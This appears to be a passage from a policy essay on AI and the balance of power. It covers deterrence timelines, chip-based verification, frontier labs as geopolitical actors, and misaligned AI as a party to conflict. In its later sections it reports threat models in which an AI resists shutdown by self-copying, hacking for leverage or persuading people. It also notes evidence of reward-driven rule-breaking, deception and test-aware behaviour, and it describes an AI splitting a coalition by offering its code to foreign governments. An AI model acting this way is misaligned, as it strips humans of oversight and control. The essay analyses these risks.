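Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which is one company's results on tasks with clear answers. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

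### An illustrative calculation

In a simple model, the faster the leader advances, the further a rival falls behind while it detects the change and responds. The model measures AI progress in years at the rival's pace, so the rival advances by 1 each year and the leader by s. If the rival starts G0 years behind, the gap after t years is G0 + (s − 1)t. For example, a rival might start half a year behind, take 3 months to notice that the leader has sped up, and take another 12 months to respond. When its response takes effect, it is 1.75 years behind if s = 2 and 4.25 years behind if s = 4.

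Suppose also that a rival can no longer catch up once the leader is two years ahead. At s = 2 the leader needs 18 months to open that gap, so a rival that takes 15 months to respond has three months to spare. At s = 4 the leader needs 6 months, and the same rival is nine months too late. The table also includes two of the lower and higher figures from METR's assessment, treated as if they measured a lead over a rival whose pace had not changed.

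| Leader's pace (s) | Gap after 15 months | Time to open a two-year gap | Gap if the rival copies everything six months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 years | 45 months | 0.7 years |
| 2 | 1.75 years | 18 months | 1.0 years |
| 2.9 | 2.9 years | 9 months | 1.45 years |
| 4 | 4.25 years | 6 months | 2.0 years |

If the leader's pace is 1.4, a rival could wait years before acting, but at 2.9 it would already be too late after 15 months. A rival that is unsure of the leader's pace therefore cannot be sure it has time to respond. Assuming a constant pace may also overstate how long the rival has. If the leader's pace starts at 2 and doubles to 4 after six months, the gap after 15 months is 3.25 years.

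Copying changes the result because it makes the rival's progress depend on the leader's. If the rival reproduces every advance six months late, its gap is s × 0.5 years and stops growing unless the leader speeds up again. A single theft has a shorter effect. If the rival steals the leader's best model after a year and can use it fully, the gap falls to zero, but three months later it is back to 0.25 years at s = 2 or 0.75 years at s = 4.

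Both cases assume that the rival can fully use what it copies. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might not be competitive even with the same models, because it has fewer chips. Copying also slows if the leader stops releasing its best systems and guards them well.

Responses also differ in what they can achieve. A rival that builds up its own AI until it matches the leader's pace stops the gap from growing, but it must move faster than the leader to close the gap. Sabotage slows the leader. If an attack halts the leader for six months while the rival keeps working, the rival catches up by six months, but a leader that then resumes at s = 4 regains that lead in two months. Faster progress by the leader therefore makes each act of sabotage less useful, unless the saboteur can keep repeating it.

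### Whether rivals would be caught unawares

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make a rival's labs easier to see, which answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem. But it leaves open whether MAIM, or any other form of balancing, can work despite poor visibility.

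They write that most projections give an intelligence recursion "months to years" to produce superintelligence, which they say would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. But in the example above, a rival that needs 15 months would succeed if the process took years and fail if it took a few months. Sabotage prepared in advance could be much quicker, which is a reason to expect states to prefer it to a long build-up.

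The recursion may also have no clear starting point. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observes that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so a leader can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. He adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threshold need not be precise to deter, and that a state can use early, limited sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. That seems plausible for deterrence, but a government still has to decide when the danger is real.

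Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that American labs probably cannot keep China from following their technical work, because China has capable spies and a strong interest in American AI. If takeoff is very slow, he argues, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. If it takes months to years, he thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond, though a very fast takeoff may blindside it.

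Delaney names two ways China could fail to respond to an American lead in time. The first is an unexpected algorithmic jump, which he thinks would be surprising given how steady progress has been. The second is that Beijing might follow American research closely but misread what it meant, given the scepticism about superintelligence among influential people in China. The second is more worrying because China has apparently shown little alarm so far. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment from an American monopoly on superintelligence.

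In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises under deep uncertainty. She therefore disagrees that speed is the main danger. In her view, reaching AGI sooner could be safer because a shorter period of uncertainty would leave fewer occasions for miscalculation.

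Kreps's argument depends on there being enough transparency for governments to follow benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. Without that transparency, faster development shortens the ambiguous period but also leaves rivals less time to respond. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks competition encourages labs to cut corners on safety and that the pace of change makes crises likely. Greater transparency would ease the concerns of both, though Brundage would still want binding safety standards.

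### What verification could change

Better monitoring helps rivals only modestly, because most of the delay lies in responding. If the rival in the example noticed the leader's acceleration at once, it would end up 1.5 years behind instead of 1.75 at s = 2, and 3.5 instead of 4.25 at s = 4. Verification can do more if it also restrains the leader or warns rivals before the acceleration starts.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs inspections to detect. Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, but the earlier limit would mean forgoing some of the benefits of advanced AI.

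Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building verification into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that could report what the chip had computed or block computations that broke agreed rules. Rivals who did not trust each other could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Inspectors would also test a random sample of chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

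Aarne and Petrie describe "balance of power guarantees", meant to stop any major state from getting too far ahead in AI. States could cap the computing power used to train a model or the capabilities of the finished system. They could also agree to share leading models, or give each bloc a veto through licences that chips need to keep running. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use this veto mainly as leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, and they liken the veto to a less explosive version of MAIM.

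Each option has weaknesses. A cap on computing power would not prevent better algorithms, and a state with more chips could run more AI researchers to develop them. A cap on capabilities would require tests that developers could not fool, and disagreements over today's models suggest that such tests would be hard to design. Older chips without the safeguards would need separate monitoring. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the arrangement by producing unrestricted ones, although this would take time and give other states warning.

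The political difficulty is at least as great, because these guarantees would require the leader to give up much of its advantage. Aarne and Petrie expect a leader to prefer "sovereignty guarantees", which are promises not to use AI to threaten other states' security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. These would let it keep its lead, but verifying them over the long run could require monitoring its entire research system. Lagging states would do better to press for a balance of power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage. To do that, they would have to take the danger seriously before the leader pulls far ahead.

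## Whether states are still the only parties that count

An agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit AI would achieve little if the companies that build AI could ignore it. Waltz's theory doesn't cover this problem because its only parties are states. Kaufman and colleagues used a broader standard, autonomous action. By that standard, a frontier lab is a party if it can act abroad against its own government's wishes, and an AI system is a party if it can act against the wishes of every government and company.

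### Frontier labs as geopolitical actors

*The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls frontier labs "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". His main reason is that governments depend on the labs, which have most of the ability to build new models and most of the insight into what those models can do. The American government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. In contrast, public money drove earlier advances in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet.

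Segal also describes ways firms could use their position against governments. They could set technical and safety standards before regulators do. In a dispute over taxes or content moderation, they could cut a weaker state off from data, computing power or models. If a lab reached superintelligence, it could launch cyberattacks or design new weapons to seize power.

The spending figures are weak evidence for Segal's view. They show who is building the technology, but not who can decide how to use it, and they leave out defence research. A lab's ability to cut off a weaker state matters more, because great powers coerce smaller ones in the same way. But Segal presents this as a possibility and gives no case of a lab doing it.

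The one dispute Segal describes shows the government and the company depending on each other. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate other firms, while the American military was using Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran. In China, Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command, although firms and the state do not always want the same things. The assumption that only states count therefore fits China better than the United States.

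Companies can also influence how a government sees its rivals. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one AI race among a few companies and another between the two superpowers. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year and argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which foreign threats were exaggerated by groups that had privileged information and a stake in competitive policies. If states balance against threats, as Walt argued, a company that changes a government's view of a threat can affect whether that government balances at all.

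In the section "Control, Closing, and Securitization" of his 2018 agenda, Dafoe raises the opposite possibility, that states may take charge of AI research, stop its open publication and treat it as a matter of national security. He also describes a scenario in which a leading lab concludes that a big push could give it superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in strategic domains such as cyber operations and signals intelligence. In that scenario, a company would know about a breakthrough before any government did, and something similar happened in 2026.

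### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Both companies made their discoveries while testing unreleased models. The flaws do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both had promptly told the American government, and they consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

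The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted them to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Private talks had been going on since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* in Axios (VandeHei 2026). The labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

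In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But a day later, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of that report in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google had almost stopped its cryptography research in November. These details come from unnamed sources, and VandeHei, writing on the same day as Reuters, said it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

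All three parts of Dafoe's heading appear in this episode. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. The companies have restricted access to their discoveries and withheld their methods. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. But in early December the rules were still proposals and the pause was still only a request.

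Outside cryptography, the American government has relied mostly on the companies' consent. Ferguson notes that a June 2026 executive order asks some of them to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $10 million, which he says is less than one senior researcher at a top lab earns.

On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord does not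 show whether the government or the companies have more power, since a government might accept voluntary commitments because it prefers not to give orders that it could give, or because it depends on the labs and has no better option.

### Whether labs are instruments of the state

Labs have no territory or army. A state polices the land their data centres stand on, and its laws govern their staff and bank accounts. A government that felt threatened enough could take a lab over. On the view that only states count, labs resemble the aircraft manufacturers of earlier wars, private firms whose output adds to national power. A Chinese lab that caught up with American labs would contribute to China's internal balancing, whatever the lab's motives.

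This reply is convincing about physical force, but a government that seized a lab would not automatically gain its researchers' cooperation or their understanding of the models. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for dangers. A takeover would also take time, which matters if a lead can grow within months.

Only a disagreement between a lab and its government can show whether the lab is an instrument of the state or an independent power. Reporting the discoveries to Washington fits both readings, since a company acting for itself would also want official help with a dangerous finding. Accepting a pause while arguing publicly against slowing such research is better evidence of state control, but the companies gave up little because cryptography is a small part of their business. An order to delay a flagship model, or to hand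 over its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would be a harder test. The models that VandeHei says the administration rejected or pulled back may be such cases, but he does not name them or say how the companies responded.

A lab would show independence by refusing such an order and continuing to operate, by negotiating security terms with a foreign government without its own government's approval, or by moving its best models abroad to escape control. Several labs could also show independence by agreeing to withhold a capability from every state. A lab is an instrument of the state if it obeys even when this badly harms its own interests, and lets the government decide who sees its best results. The evidence so far suggests that the American government tends to control labs where it sees an urgent danger and leaves them wide discretion elsewhere.

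Arms control could include companies as well as states. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. They expect companies to join for commercial reasons, such as sales to governments and access to lucrative markets. Companies would then be parties to the arrangement, but states would control much of what companies gain by joining.

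### AI systems as a party

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would be a more radical exception because no state could direct it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy and put itself at the top. But a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch", leaving the state that had won the race as powerless as the states it had beaten.

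Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI system may act differently in use than in training, because developers reward it for doing what they want, but many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. Power, resources and survival would help it achieve almost any goal. They see a resemblance to Waltz's neorealist theory, in which states seek security whatever else they want. A superintelligent system would therefore have reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It could copy itself across the internet, hack into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage, or persuade people to leave it running.

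Rendall and colleagues believe that racing makes this outcome more likely, because it takes time and money from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes cooperation between rivals harder. The least cautious project may also decide the result for everyone. Aschenbrenner concludes the opposite, arguing that the United States could give up part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the government would choose to do so, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. A lead creates time for safety work, but a government that cannot measure its rivals' progress will be reluctant to use that time.

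They treat loss of control as uncertain. They quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

### Why humans and AI might fail to strike a bargain

An AI could become a party without being superintelligent. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. They could fight something like a civil war inside existing states without having a government of their own.

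Goldstein uses Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1. Let p be one side's chance of winning a war and d the share of the pot that war destroys. That side can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and its opponent can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − d, which is less than the whole pot, so some peaceful division is always better for both. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each side can expect 0.4 from fighting and would do better with half the pot.

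The bargain can fail if the sides disagree about their chances of winning a war. Suppose humans and AIs each put their own chance at 70 per cent. Each then expects 0.56 from war, and no division of the pot can give both sides that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, no one has fought such a war, and humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. Each side also knows things about itself that the other does not and has an incentive to bluff.

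Even sides that agree on their odds of winning a war may be unable to trust each other's promises when power is shifting. Suppose humans and AIs have one pot worth 1 to divide now and another worth 1 later. The winner of a war now takes both pots, the winner of a later war takes only the second, and either war destroys a fifth of what the winner takes. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning now but only a 10 per cent chance later. Fighting now is worth 1.44 to them (0.9 × 0.8 × 2). If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 now and 0.28 later, because the AIs would accept no less than the 0.72 they could then expect from war (0.9 × 0.8 × 1). That gives humans at most 1.28, which is less than they can expect from fighting now.

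Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans the whole pot now and half of it later, for a total of 1.5. But once the AIs were stronger, they would have no reason to keep to it. Humans therefore have a motive to act preventively, and AIs that expect an attack have a motive to strike first. Rendall and colleagues call this a security dilemma, since both sides might attack even though both would rather cooperate.

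Goldstein expects AI power to shift suddenly, because new abilities can appear abruptly as developers scale up training and because AI could improve itself. He also thinks compromise would be hardest on the most important issues, such as whether an AI is allowed to improve itself or humans are allowed to switch it off, because any concession on them would change the balance of power. Conventions that limit human wars, such as respect for borders and civilians, may not carry over to a war with an opponent that has no cities or territory. Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence has the same weakness, because it depends on the opponent having cities to lose.

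To make war less likely, Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics. Salib and Goldstein (2026) would give AIs the right to make contracts and hold property, as corporations can. Enforceable contracts could make promises easier to trust, but only while the courts were more powerful than the AIs that used them.

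Goldstein's model does not cover AI systems far stronger than humans. Such a system would lose almost nothing in a war with humans, so it would have little reason to bargain. Balancing against it would also be futile, so any attempt to balance against AI would have to come before AI became that strong.

### What current systems show

So far, the evidence bears mainly on the first step of this argument, that training can produce systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Rendall and colleagues cite systems that knowingly broke rules to earn a reward, and note that examples of deception are already appearing. Frontier systems can often tell when developers are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so good conduct in a test is weak evidence of how a system will act in use.

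Such behaviour is unintended, but it does not show that any current system is seeking power for itself. Breaking a rule to earn a reward is also far from holding independent political power, which would require a system to have its own resources and be able to keep operating after its developer tried to stop it.

### Whether states would unite against an AI

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. He calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition. If analysts may imagine any capability that physics allows, he argues, they can invent endless threats that have no defence, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research by force. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do, such as predict a general's choice of attack if the general decided by tossing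 a coin in private.

Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Their example shows that an unimaginable threat can be real, but it doesn't help a government estimate how likely such a threat is. The limits Fearon describes apply mainly to an AI that has to defeat a state's armed forces. He is not sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. He says he has no considered view on AI systems with their own agency, so his doubts about superintelligence are not an argument that AI could never become a party.

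If an AI threatened every state, Walt's version of the theory predicts that states would balance against it together. Rendall and colleagues give some grounds for expecting this. No state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has reason to share methods of controlling AI. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

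States balance against the threats they perceive. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and a misaligned system would have reason to hide its goals. Governments may also fear one another more than they fear AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

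An AI could also divide the states opposing it. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence could send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted would be bandwagoning for profit. An effective coalition would have to form while AI systems were still weak enough to stop, which is when governments would have the least evidence that they needed one.
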